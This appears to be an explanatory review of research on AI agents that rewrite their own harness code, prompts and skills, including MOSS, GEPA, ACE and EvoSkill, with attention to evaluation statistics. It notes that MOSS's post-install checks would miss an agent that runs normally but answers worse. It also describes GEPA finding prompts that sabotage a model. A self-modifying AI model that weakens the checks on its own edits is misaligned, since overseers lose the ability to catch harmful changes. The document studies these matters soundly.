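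The 60.6 is the average of three runs, which differed by less than one point. The gain for GLM-5.3-Flash was within the margin of error.

GPT-5.6 Sol's new harness also did better on five benchmarks that the search had never used, by 12.5 points on average. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a large collection of documents. A single broad search could print tens of millions of characters. The original harness passed all of this output to the model, exceeded the input limit and crashed on 65 tasks. The new harness cut long outputs, and the agent then answered 57 of those 65 correctly, and its score on the benchmark rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

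A repair that helps on one benchmark can cause damage on another. In the rounds on the new benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol limited how many images the agent could view and set a deadline for delivering the answer, and its score on tasks with images rose by 10.4 points. But the last edit also included a rule that made one category of the earlier assistant tasks impossible to complete, and the score on the benchmark containing those tasks fell from 47% to 38%. The model had been given 20 old tasks to guard against this kind of regression, but none were from the affected category.

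GPT-5.6 Luna did worst because it misdiagnosed a fault from its own logs. In the first round, it added code to delete old messages from long conversations. In tasks with a user, this could delete the user's requests. The agent then inspected its surroundings repeatedly, trying to work out what to do, until time ran out. Luna attributed the repetition to wasted effort, and over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Each cut made the fault worse. Luna could change every line of the harness, and the repair was simple, but it didn't identify the deletions as the cause of the repetition.

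### Whether the failure guides the edit

A rising score doesn't show that the diagnoses were right. If a system tries many changes and builds on those that happen to work, its best score will go up even if the proposer learns nothing from the failures it reads.

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes it possible to test this, because it draws the failed task at random. If the diagnosis shapes the edit in a way that matters, the child should solve the task behind the edit more often than it solves other tasks its parent failed. For an edit that began from a failed task e, He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, calculates

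d = Y(e) − (average of Y over the parent's other failed tasks),

where Y is 1 if the child solves a task and 0 if it doesn't. If it makes no difference which failure o1 reads, d averages zero, however good or bad the edits are.

The public logs contained 145 edits that allowed this comparison. The child solved the task that prompted the edit in 12 of them (8.3%), while chance alone would have given about 16. The rate for the parent's other failures was 11.6%. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0. If reading a failure had raised the chance of repairing it by 10 points, the analysis would have detected this 96% of the time, but it could have missed a smaller effect.

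The logs may still have been useful. o1 is prompted to propose a general improvement, and an edit that removes a cause shared by every failure will help the other failed tasks as much as the chosen one. Early in the SWE-bench run, three failures from two repositories led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines. That change was sensible, but o1 could perhaps have proposed it from the code alone.

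Individual edits also had mixed results on SWE-bench. Of the 58 tasks that both parent and child had attempted, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. The average gain per edit was 1.1 points. To test whether selection could account for the rest of the improvement, He simulated the search with edits that were no better than neutral on average but varied as much as the real ones. Across the simulated searches, the best agent's median score was 51%, close to the 50% that the real search reached. Because the simulation takes its settings from the same logs, it shows only that selection among such edits would have been enough to produce this result. It does not rule out other causes.

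The simulation also casts doubt on the earlier comparison between agents that edit themselves and a fixed agent that makes every edit. In 90% of simulated searches, the best score fell between 37% and 65% with self-editing agents, and between 31% and 59% with the fixed agent. With ranges this wide, the difference between 50% and 39%, each from a single run, could easily be luck.

Self-editing did have one clear advantage in the logs, which was that it produced working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49% of the agents' edits to themselves produced a working agent, against 33% when the original agent made every edit. The original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, as the code moved further from the starting version, while the self-editing agents' rate rose from 43% to 55%. Self-editing therefore gave more working agents to select from. But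 the better agents' edits did not raise the score by more, as would be expected if getting better at coding also made agents better at self-repair.

Small models diagnosed errors more successfully in controlled experiments, but their revisions did not improve overall performance. Qwen3-4B followed a short page of written instructions while answering reasoning questions, then revised the instructions after seeing one wrong answer and the correct one. With the revised instructions, it answered that question correctly 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other questions it had got wrong, so the feedback did direct the edit. But the overall score fell by 19 points, largely because the revisions dropped or reworded a line that kept answers short and in the right format.

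The result reversed when the instructions contained planted mistakes, which gave many failures a common cause: revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average. But the model never identified a planted rule as wrong. Under one such rule, numbers had to be written as words, so the agent answered "five" where the grader required "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the diagnosis was that the agent had failed to follow the rule, when following it had caused the failure. None of the 12 revisions fixed the fault, and two restated the rule more firmly. GPT-5.6 Luna made the same kind of error, though this model was far smaller and its task far simpler.

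A second study included an agent whose helper code could be edited, but not its instructions. Showing the editor the exact failure instead of a similar one made no detectable difference to whether it repaired that failure. But when the experimenters restricted the edit to the helper function responsible for the failure, the agent scored 6.8 points higher on new tasks than when the editor could rewrite everything. In practice, the editor has to find the faulty function itself, which is the hard part of the diagnosis and gets harder as the amount of editable code grows.

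### More evidence, or a better editor

Basing a diagnosis on more than one failure can improve it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the archive and the self-editing but adds two kinds of comparison. The agent can compare its own runs on two tasks to look for a common weakness, or it can read a run on the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive to see what that agent did differently. These comparisons need no extra testing because the records already exist.

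They explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a harness consists of many small parts, some of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if every part it relies on is sound. After a failure, the editor picks a suspect from a set C of candidate parts. If it repairs a faulty part with probability s once it has picked one, its chance of a successful repair is

p = s × (faulty parts in C) / (all parts in C).

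Say a failed task relies on five parts, one of them faulty. The chance is s/5. If a second failed task relies on the faulty part and only one of the other four, comparing the two leaves two suspects, and the chance rises to s/2. But this works only if the failures have the same cause. If they don't, the parts they share may all be sound, and an editor who searches only those parts will miss both faults. Liu and colleagues' proof that comparisons help assumes that the failures have the same cause.

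One test compared the method with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses parents by how well all their descendants perform. Both searches used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and each had a budget of 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3% with comparisons and to 73.3% without them, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, it rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with comparisons and to 77.9% without them, a much wider gap.

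The harness developed on Polyglot also did better on benchmarks not used in the search. It raised the score on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the rival's harness lowered it to 13.3%. These results suggest that the comparisons helped the agent make more broadly useful changes.

How much each comparison contributes is less certain. Without the comparison across tasks, the Polyglot score was 79.7%, and without the comparison between agents it was 74.6%. The second score is lower than the 77.9% of the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which makes neither comparison. Removing one useful feature shouldn't hurt a system more than removing both, so differences of a few points here are probably due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expense limited how many searches they could run. They also note that good evidence doesn't guarantee a good edit,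 because a language model still has to interpret the evidence.

*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model that writes the edits. This editor is separate from the agent it repairs and has nine billion parameters, small by current standards. It reads a summary of the agent's failures on a batch of tasks and writes a patch that can act at four points: when a task starts, before the model chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and after the result comes back. A patch might correct a malformed action before it reaches the environment, or intervene when the agent gets stuck.

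The editor first learned from about 1,000 working patches written by a much larger model, GPT-5.5. It then learned by trial and error. For each set of failures it wrote eight patches, and the agent reran the whole batch with each one, including the tasks it had already solved. The reward for a patch P was the average change in the agent's results on the n tasks of the batch,

Δ(P) = (1/n) Σ (Rᵢᴾ − Rᵢ⁰),

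where Rᵢ⁰ is the result on task i without the patch and Rᵢᴾ the result with it. A patch that repaired two tasks and broke two others earned nothing. Training made the editor more likely to write patches like those that beat the average of their group of eight. The reward depends on what a patch does when it runs, so a plausible diagnosis that leads to a useless edit gains the editor nothing.

The trained editor's patches raised the agent's success rate from 44.3% to 53.6% across three benchmarks, which covered online shopping, household tasks in a text-based world and database queries. When Shao and colleagues trained the agent itself on the tasks, its success rate without patches rose to 59.2%, and patches from an editor trained for this improved agent raised it further, to 64.2%. Much larger models that were prompted to write patches, but not trained to, produced small or unreliable gains,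 and some of their patches made the agent worse at shopping.

The set-up favours the editor in one respect, because the agent tries each patch on the same batch of tasks whose failures the editor read before writing it. No patch carries over to the next batch. The results show that a small model can learn to turn failures into working repairs, but not whether those repairs would help on tasks the editor had not seen, as they would need to in an agent that keeps its edits.

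## A repair to a deployed agent, step by step

MOSS repairs an agent that people already use, whereas the searches described so far improved agents on benchmarks. Cai and colleagues built it for OpenClaw, which answers users on Slack, Discord and other channels and keeps their sessions, memory and credentials between conversations. They argue that no single benchmark score captures what such an agent is for, so MOSS works from recorded failures. Their paper, published in May 2026, documents one repair.

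### Collecting the failures

A scheduled job reads each conversation from where it last stopped and cuts the new material into segments. A model grades each segment on several points, and any segment with weak or missing points joins a batch for that conversation. When a user complains, the agent runs a command that scans the session immediately, which can also add segments to the batch. When a batch reaches eight segments, the default limit, MOSS closes it and opens another. The repair begins when the user orders it through the agent.

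For the case study, Cai and colleagues skipped this step and chose the failures themselves. They took four tasks from the benchmark in *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 300 office, media and consultation tasks. The four tasks are two problems, each in Chinese and English. In one, the agent lists the most urgent support tickets and works out whether staff met the deadline promised for each. In the other, it traces failed restocking jobs through several services and reports which connection is broken and which stock is short.

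OpenClaw, running on the model DeepSeek V3.2, gave partial answers. It left out tickets, marked others as having incomplete data, and sometimes attached a customer's name to the wrong ticket.

### From diagnosis to verdict

MOSS hands the editing to an outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, and calls it separately for each stage. MOSS's own program controls the order of the stages and acts on the results, but "self-rewriting" is a loose description because the outside agent edits the code. The case study doesn't name the coding agent, and its model may have been much stronger than the DeepSeek model whose failures it was repairing.

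Before the first stage, MOSS grades the original transcripts on four to seven points per task, each as strong, adequate, weak or missing. It keeps the same points throughout the repair. Here the transcripts did badly on the order of tool calls, the extraction of information and the reporting of results. The seven stages then went as follows:

1. Locate produced a diagnosis without proposing a fix. OpenClaw usually fetched data with general-purpose commands instead of the tools meant for the job, and the harness added no guidance to results that arrived that way. When the agent packed several lookups into one shell command, a parsing fault also merged the outputs, so that it was unclear which result belonged to which item.
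2. Plan specified which files to change, what logic to add and what to leave alone.
3. Plan-Review approved the plan without revisions. It could have rejected the plan for targeting the wrong part of the system or for being too narrow.
4. Implement wrote the change as a single commit.
5. Code-Review compared the commit with the plan and approved it. After a rejection, MOSS would have restored the files and tried again.
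6. Task-Evaluate graded new transcripts from the changed agent on the same points as before.
7. Verdict compared the two sets of grades and declared the batch fixed.

The new transcripts come from a trial that runs after Code-Review and before Task-Evaluate. MOSS builds the changed agent into a container image, a package with the program and everything it needs to run, and starts several short-lived containers from it. In each container, the agent retries the failed tasks several times, with no connection to the live system or the users' data. Cai and colleagues added this step because some faults, such as two processes interfering with each other, appear only when the program runs.

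MOSS compares the new version's attempts with stored transcripts instead of rerunning the old version, and in live use it stores those transcripts because they went badly. Suppose an agent fails a certain kind of request 30% of the time. If the unchanged agent retried a batch of its failures, it would succeed on about 70% of them, so a useless edit could look like a good repair. Running the old version alongside the new one in the same containers would remove this bias. The case study's published scores are less exposed to it because they average three runs of each version.

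If the verdict had been that the batch needed more work, MOSS would have started another round and used the new grades to guide the next diagnosis. It also stops after several rounds in a row without improvement.

### Installing the new version

After a successful verdict, MOSS tells the user in conversation that a new version is ready and waits for permission to install it. Once the user agrees, a supervising program outside the container stops the old version and starts the new one with the same user data attached.

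The supervisor checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. It tests whether the container is running, whether the agent has sent a signal within the last 30 seconds, and whether two status commands succeed. If three checks in a row pass, the swap is final. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last version known to work, which it looks up in a separate record so that an outdated request can't cause a loop of rollbacks.

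These checks can catch a program that crashes or hangs, but an agent that starts normally and gives worse answers will pass all of them. The user's consent is the only other check at this point, and in the experiment a script gave it. The experiment therefore shows that the system can install a repair, but it did not test whether users would recognise a bad one.

### What the 177 lines do

The commit changed three files, adding 177 lines and deleting one. One file is a new set of tests, and the other two contain the repair, which has two parts.

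In the first part of the repair, the harness attaches a note on how to use the data whenever a general-purpose command returns data about several items at once. The code guarantees that the note arrives with the data. This may well work better than a general instruction thousands of words earlier, though the model can still ignore the note.

The second part is a check that runs before each tool call and blocks one pattern of shell command, which batches several lookups together. The model can't override the check, but the block only helps if the model then makes the lookups one at a time. As Cai and colleagues describe the commit, the check keeps the agent from triggering the parsing fault that merged the outputs, but neither part corrects the fault itself.

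Cai and colleagues present this as a fix in a place that earlier systems for deployed agents cannot reach. They are right about where the code sits, but a text edit might still have fixed the failure. A prompt could have told the agent to use the purpose-built tools and to look up one item per command. The failure is therefore more like the truncated log in the earlier example, which a prompt could work around, than like the hooks that ran in the wrong order before the model had read anything. The prompt might have worked less often than the block, or not at all with this model, but nobody tried it on these failures.

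### The scores

Claw-Eval's grader scored both versions. It played no part in MOSS's own verdict, so the loop could not aim at its scores directly. Each score is the mean of three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket deadlines, Chinese | 0.3273 | 0.5330 | +0.2057 |
| Ticket deadlines, English | 0.2527 | 0.5453 | +0.2926 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.2213 | 0.4567 | +0.2354 |
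| Restocking, English | 0.2090 | 0.9049 | +0.6959 |
| Mean | 0.2526 | 0.6100 | +0.3574 |

Only the English restocking task has a mean above the pass mark of 0.75, and it accounts for nearly half of the total gain. MOSS marked the batch as fixed after one round even though the other three tasks were still well below the pass mark, so its internal grading was more lenient than the benchmark's. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still had difficulty calculating times and classifying tickets.

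A low score on this benchmark also needs careful reading. Ye and colleagues combine task completion with robustness, meaning recovery from tool errors, and multiply the result by a safety score:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), where α + β = 1.

Robustness counts as 1 when no tool returns an error, so a run that completes nothing can still score β if it breaks no safety rule. Some of a baseline score such as 0.21 may come from this automatic credit.

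Three runs are a small sample for this kind of task. When Ye and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 in their own harness, it passed 71.4% of the 161 general tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 42.2% all three times. The agent therefore both passed and failed on 29% of the tasks.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the noise. Across the models they tested, the average score on the general tasks typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points out of 100. If the tasks vary independently, a single task varies by about 1.2 × √161 ≈ 15 points, or 0.15 on the scale in the table. The gain in the mean of four tasks, with three runs before and three after, then has a standard error of

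0.15 × √(2/12) ≈ 0.06.

The observed gain of 0.36 is about six times the standard error. Even if these tasks in OpenClaw varied twice as much, the gain would be about three times the standard error, so the repaired agent probably did better on these four tasks. The gains on single tasks are less certain. The gain on the Chinese ticket task was 0.21, less than twice the standard error for one task, which is about 0.12.

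The repair had uneven results on the Chinese restocking task. One of the three runs passed, so it scored at least 0.75. The three scores sum to 1.37, so the other two averaged at most 0.31, compared with an average of 0.22 before the repair. The repair apparently worked in one run and did little in the other two, although the model, harness and task were the same in all three. Such variation is expected from a fix that depends partly on how the model responds to it.

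### What the test leaves out

Cai and colleagues used the same four tasks to make the repair and to test it. They say they chose a controlled demonstration over realism. The tasks are two problems, each in Chinese and English, so the edit could fit details of these problems and fail on a third. The two language versions of a problem aren't independent tests. *Reward Engine* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, treats such pairs as two versions of one scenario.

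This weakness is common. Shao and colleagues also rewarded their trained editor for results on the tasks that supplied the failures, and they leave scoring on unseen tasks to future work. *Sports Agent* (2026) does test a repair on unseen questions. Its agent answers questions about sports statistics, and the prompt had let it skip the database when the model treated the answer as already known. In a comparison of two basketball players, the agent added figures it had never retrieved. Skipping the database caused failures on several types of question, so the repair changed the general prompt. The average score on the unseen questions rose from 65.31 to 71.10. This gain is smaller than MOSS's, on a different scale and for an easier kind of fault, but it is better evidence that the repair will help with new questions.

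The MOSS test also had no way to detect harm. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTHE*, give a formula that shows why. Five of the eight researchers on that later paper had also worked on MOSS. Consider an edit that acts only when some trigger fires, as MOSS's check acts only on batched commands. Let m be the share of runs in which the trigger fires, and π the share of those runs that would have failed without the edit. Let r be the chance that the edit rescues a run that would have failed, and u the chance that it spoils one that would have succeeded. If the edit changes nothing when the trigger doesn't fire, the success rate changes by

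Δ = m[πr − (1 − π)u].

Suppose the trigger fires in half of all runs, and the edit rescues 40% of the failures it touches and spoils 10% of the successes. On a batch of tasks that the agent always fails, π is 1 and the success rate rises by 20 points. Now suppose that in everyday use 90% of the runs with batched commands would have succeeded without the edit. Then π is 0.1, and the same edit lowers the success rate by 2.5 points. These numbers are invented, but the case study has the same problem. It used tasks the agent was already failing, so (1 − π) was close to zero and the test provided almost no information about u. Batching lookups is often a sensible way to save time, and a rule against it might well hinder other work.

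Nie and colleagues also prove that eliminating a failure signal does not by itself establish an improvement, even when the signal appears only on wrong answers. After MOSS's repair, the blocked commands will disappear from the logs whether or not the audits are correct.

### Whether MOSS was the only system of its kind

Cai and colleagues call MOSS the only system that can change the harness. They mean the only one for deployed agents, since they credit the Darwin Gödel Machine and others with editing source code in research settings. They compare MOSS with four rivals and mark one of them, Nous Research's Hermes Agent, as changing only skills and memory. But their reference list includes a companion project, Hermes Agent Self-Evolution, and describes it as evolving "skills, tool descriptions, system prompts, and code". The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

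According to *Hermes Agent’s self-improvement narrative is not supported by the current codebase* (2026), a check by the pseudonymous site theorydelta, only the first of the project's five phases had shipped by 31 May 2026. That phase optimised skills, and the work on code was still planned. If so, MOSS's claim held when the paper came out, but only for released software.

It has since gone out of date, because *Ouroboros* (August 2026) describes an agent that turns bugs and feedback from its ordinary work into reviewed changes to its own harness. One instance did this during months of contact with people across seven communication channels. The deployment is a second example of the practice, but it followed a single line of versions with no controlled comparison, so it doesn't show whether text edits could have done the same.

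### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would repair the same failures twice, once by editing only text and once by editing text and code. Both repairs would start from the same agent and logs, use the same model to write the edits, and have the same limit on attempts. The text-only repair would need a clear rule on whether scripts inside skills can be edited.

The failures should come from a random sample of the agent's logs. If researchers pick them by hand, the result will depend on how many hook-order faults and how many vague instructions they choose. Before anyone attempts a repair, reviewers should record whether each fault occurs where the model could act on it. If the argument for code access is right, code edits should do much better than text edits on faults where the model can't act. On the other faults, code edits might only be more reliable.

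Each repaired agent would then attempt three sets of unseen tasks: new tasks with the same fault, tasks the old version could already do, and unrelated work. *Harness-S* (2026) does a smaller version of this while searching for edits. It tests each candidate edit on at most 30 tasks, including up to 10 the agent had already solved, to see whether the agent can still solve them. Translations of the same problem would have to be kept together, so that a repair made using the Chinese version doesn't get credit for solving the English version as an unseen task.

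Another group should keep the original harness and use the same amount of computing for extra attempts. Nie and colleagues included such a control in a test on database queries. The fixed harness scored 12.7%, running it ten times and voting on the result scored 16.0%, and their evolved harness scored 48.7%. Extra attempts therefore explained little of that gain, though this could differ for another agent.

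The researchers would also have to check whether the winning edits changed code or only prompts. The editing agent in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* could edit the prompt, tools and other harness code, but it usually began by adding rules to the prompt.

Such a test needs many more than four tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 55% of tasks solved, at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need about 170 independent tasks. Claw-Eval's general group has 161, including translated pairs. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but two problems would still be far too few.

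In a smaller experiment on the existing repair, researchers could run OpenClaw with only the hint, with only the block, with both, and with the same advice in its prompt instead. Running each version three times on each of the four original tasks would take 48 runs. The results wouldn't show whether the repair generalises, but they could reveal a large difference in effect between a sentence in the prompt and 177 lines of code.

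## The case for changing only text

Testing a sentence in OpenClaw's prompt instead of MOSS's 177 lines would require no new container image or supervised restart. Developers who let agents edit only text value this convenience. They also value that more people can check the result, since a support manager who has never programmed can read the rule "look up one ticket at a time" and object to it. Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues (2025) add in *Agentic Context Engineering* that people can delete a single lesson when it goes out of date or when privacy law requires it. Text is also easier to move between harnesses. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode can all load skill folders, but a patch to one harness's loop is unlikely to fit another.

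Restricting edits to text limits what a mistake can break, too. A badly worded skill can't put a syntax error in the loop or delete the code that asks for permission before a payment, provided the agent can't reach the harness files through its shell. (It can still lead the agent to misuse whatever the code permits.)

In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) take more precautions when their optimiser can edit code. When it edits only skills, a new version just has to beat the current one on separate validation tasks. When it can also edit harness code, they add a list of permitted files, a compile check, a trial on five tasks, a sandbox, and human approval of the first redesign.

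Text has less of an advantage in undoing and testing edits. Shen and colleagues can undo a bad code edit with a single Git command. A new prompt may take seconds to write, but testing whether it helps takes as many runs as testing a new program.

### GEPA and the choice of prompts

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves a system's prompts without changing its code or model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version instructs the model to look for what the first search missed. If the first document gives the population of one parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

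In each round, GEPA takes a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A model then reads the full record of those runs and rewrites the prompt. The record includes the reasoning, the tool results and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

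GEPA chooses the next prompt to edit from those that score best on at least one task. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves both of those tasks and task 3 as well. It then picks A three times in four and B once in four, in proportion to the number of tasks each solves. A search that always edited the top scorer would keep editing A and never edit B, the only prompt that solves task 4.

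On six sets of tasks, mostly questions and maths problems, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 and used 24,000 runs per set, compared with about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning did better on competition maths, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen, used unchanged, also raised the score of a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by 9.0 points. Developers have since replaced both models, and these short tasks don't test what happens over a long session.

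Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for prompts that lower a model's score. Adding trivia about honey and dolphins to a maths prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's score from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began copying the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. The program never crashed, so a check for crashes would have missed the drop.

### ACE and the growing playbook

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time, which becomes risky as the text grows. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues saw this in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, whose model rewrote all its notes after each task. At one step the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

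ACE, or Agentic Context Engineering, instead keeps a list of separate lessons, called a playbook. The agent attempts a task and marks which lessons helped or misled it. A second model call, the reflector, draws new lessons from the record of the attempt, and a third, the curator, turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. ACE edits only text, but it relies on this fixed code so that the model never has to rewrite the whole playbook, which could wipe out the old lessons in one step.

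On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4. The score still reached 57.2 when the reflector had no correct answers, because the agent could tell whether its code had run. Labelling terms in financial documents doesn't provide that feedback. When the agent learned from those tasks one by one without the answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

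### EvoSkill and SkillOpt-Lite

Alzubi and colleagues, who released *EvoSkill* in March 2026, chose skills over prompts and code. They argue that an optimised prompt or program is tied to one model and task, while other agents can use a skill because it includes its own instructions and conditions for use.

In EvoSkill, one agent attempts the tasks. A second reads the failed attempts, the correct answers and a history of earlier proposals, then suggests a new skill or a change to an old one. A third writes the skill folder. The system keeps the three best versions, and a new one enters if it beats the weakest on validation questions. Each version is a Git branch with the same harness code, so gains can't come from changes to that code.

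With Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, merging skills from several searches raised accuracy on OfficeQA, a set of questions about decades of US Treasury bulletins, from 60.6% to 67.9%. The best single search reached 65.8%. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or misleading results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. Alzubi and colleagues then gave one of the SealQA skills, unchanged, to an agent working on BrowseComp, another search benchmark, and the agent's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%.

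They ran each OfficeQA version only once. With about 200 test questions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of roughly

√(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points, so the 7.3-point gain is about one and a half standard errors. The BrowseComp gain amounts to about seven questions out of 128. All three results point the same way, but none is firm by itself. Alzubi and colleagues also didn't test whether prompts or code would have transferred less well, so their main reason for choosing skills remains a hypothesis.

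EvoSkill can also write code. One of its OfficeQA skills includes a Python script that adjusts figures for inflation and fits a trend line. But the skill that transferred to BrowseComp consists of written instructions, such as to check at least three independent sources and to search for every reasonable meaning of an ambiguous term.

*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen et al., July 2026) is a simpler version of Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, which limits the size of each edit and keeps the best version found. SkillOpt-Lite saves each run as a separate file, and a coding agent searches the files for failures that several runs share. The agent then makes a small change to the skill, which the system keeps if the validation score improves. In a pilot without this validation check, a single round of edits beat the full SkillOpt on two benchmarks but lowered performance on spreadsheet tasks.

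Shen and colleagues then gave the same optimiser access to the harness code. This changed little on most of their six benchmarks, so they concentrated on spreadsheets:

| Model | Starting skill | Skill edits only | Harness edits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 29.9% | 66.2% | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 79.4% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
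| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 79.7% | 83.6% | 85.8% |

For GPT-5.4, skill edits added about 40 points, harness edits 44, and both together 45. Each kind of edit could apparently fix most of the tasks that the other fixed. This makes sense because the harness edits for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini showed the model more of the spreadsheet and made it inspect its final answer, and a skill can include instructions to do both. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, however, often got stuck repeating themselves after a failed tool call. Their harness edits detected the repetition and retried with a lower reasoning setting. A skill can include an instruction to stop repeating, but it can't change the settings of the next call.

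### Reviewed edits at Warp

Warp, which makes a terminal for software developers, uses skill edits in its daily work. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes the system. It is Warp's own account, published on the blog of its supplier, Anthropic.

Warp's engineers complained that their code-review agent left unhelpful comments. Rewriting its prompt by hand helped but took too much work, and the agent lost people's feedback whenever a session ended. Warp now gives each agent a base skill for its job. A second agent with an "improver" skill runs on a schedule to collect feedback and suggest changes.

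In one case, an agent that sorts bug reports and feature requests left off the label "ready to spec", which tells contributors that they can start planning the work. A maintainer explained in a comment on the report which label he expected and why. The improver agent later found the comment and proposed a small edit so that the label would apply even when the interface design was not settled. The proposal went through the same review as any code change, and the new rule took effect only after a person approved it.

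Segner gives no before-and-after figures, so the account shows that the process is workable but not how much it helps. Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, recommends writing down principles and the reasons for them rather than long lists of rules. Warp also assumes some feedback will be wrong and keeps a person involved to catch it.

### When more rules stop helping

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA, SkillOpt and a third optimiser, SkillAdam, on terminal work, customer service and business workflows. Every search in the main test began from a general skill written by a person. The sixteen resulting skills raised the success rate by only 0.1 points over the original, while the agents read about 16% more input tokens. The new skills had scored higher than the original on the optimisers' own small validation sets,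 but choosing the best of several identical copies of the original could have produced gains of that size by chance.

The same experiments show that text can help. On the business workflows, the hand-written skill beat having no skill by 8.6 points with one model and 9.7 with the other. When GEPA and SkillOpt started from a three-word skill, they gained 18 to 19 points on these workflows, but their final scores were about the same as when they started from the hand-written skill. They could supply the basic advice that a weak prompt lacks, but added little beyond that. This may also explain SkillOpt-Lite's large gains, since its agents started from low scores.

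The skills grew because the optimisers almost never removed anything. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 58 of 59 edits made the skill longer. Of the 337 rules they added, half told the agent to check its work again and none told it to read less. Most of the extra cost came from the additional turns that these rules caused, not from the length of the skill. If the harness sends F tokens of fixed text on every turn, and the conversation grows by h tokens per turn, a run of R turns reads

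X = RF + R(R − 1)h / 2.

With F = 10,000 and h = 1,000, an agent reads 390,000 tokens in a run of 20 turns and 451,000 in a run of 22, so 10% more turns means 16% more reading. The bill may rise by less than 16%, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, these discounts cut the cost of input by 83%.

A playbook can also turn out badly by chance. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) reports growing ACE playbooks three times in each setting. The same procedure produced both helpful playbooks and ones that lowered the score by more than 5 points. Pruning them according to the agent's own tags did not remove the harm in three of the four settings where the first playbook had done damage, so the agent's judgment of its lessons is evidently a poor substitute for testing them.

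These failures come from poor curation, which could be improved. Zhou, Peng and colleagues recommend letting the editor delete and merge rules, showing it the downsides of earlier rules, and penalizing edits that add turns. Playbooks can also help an agent that has learned to use them. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares a trained agent with and without its playbook edits. The edits helped on all four benchmarks over the first few attempts, but the benefit later disappeared on one, the code-breaking game Mastermind. Reinforcement learning had changed this agent's model, so the result may not hold for a model without that training.

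### Lessons that don't carry over

In the Carnegie Mellon master's thesis *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu (2026) tested ACE on agents that meet each task only once. AppWorld suits this kind of learning because its tasks are related and reuse the same apps. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tool-use tasks, Hu found no consistent improvement over agents that learned nothing.

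Hu then used an automated process to audit 74 Toolathlon tasks. The audit reported problems with the benchmark itself in all 74, and a well-supported fault in the agent in only 35. Hu chose tasks that agents often failed, so these results don't measure how common such problems are in Toolathlon as a whole. They also don't establish why ACE failed to help. But they do show a risk for any agent that learns from its scores. If a faulty test rejects correct work, the agent may write a rule against doing the work correctly, and an agent that edits code would be misled in the same way.

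ACE's success on AppWorld may also be partly due to help from its designers. According to *Harness as a Language* (2026), ACE's prompts for the reflector and curator contain examples of real AppWorld failures, along with the best responses to them. The prompts wouldn't contain such examples for a new benchmark.

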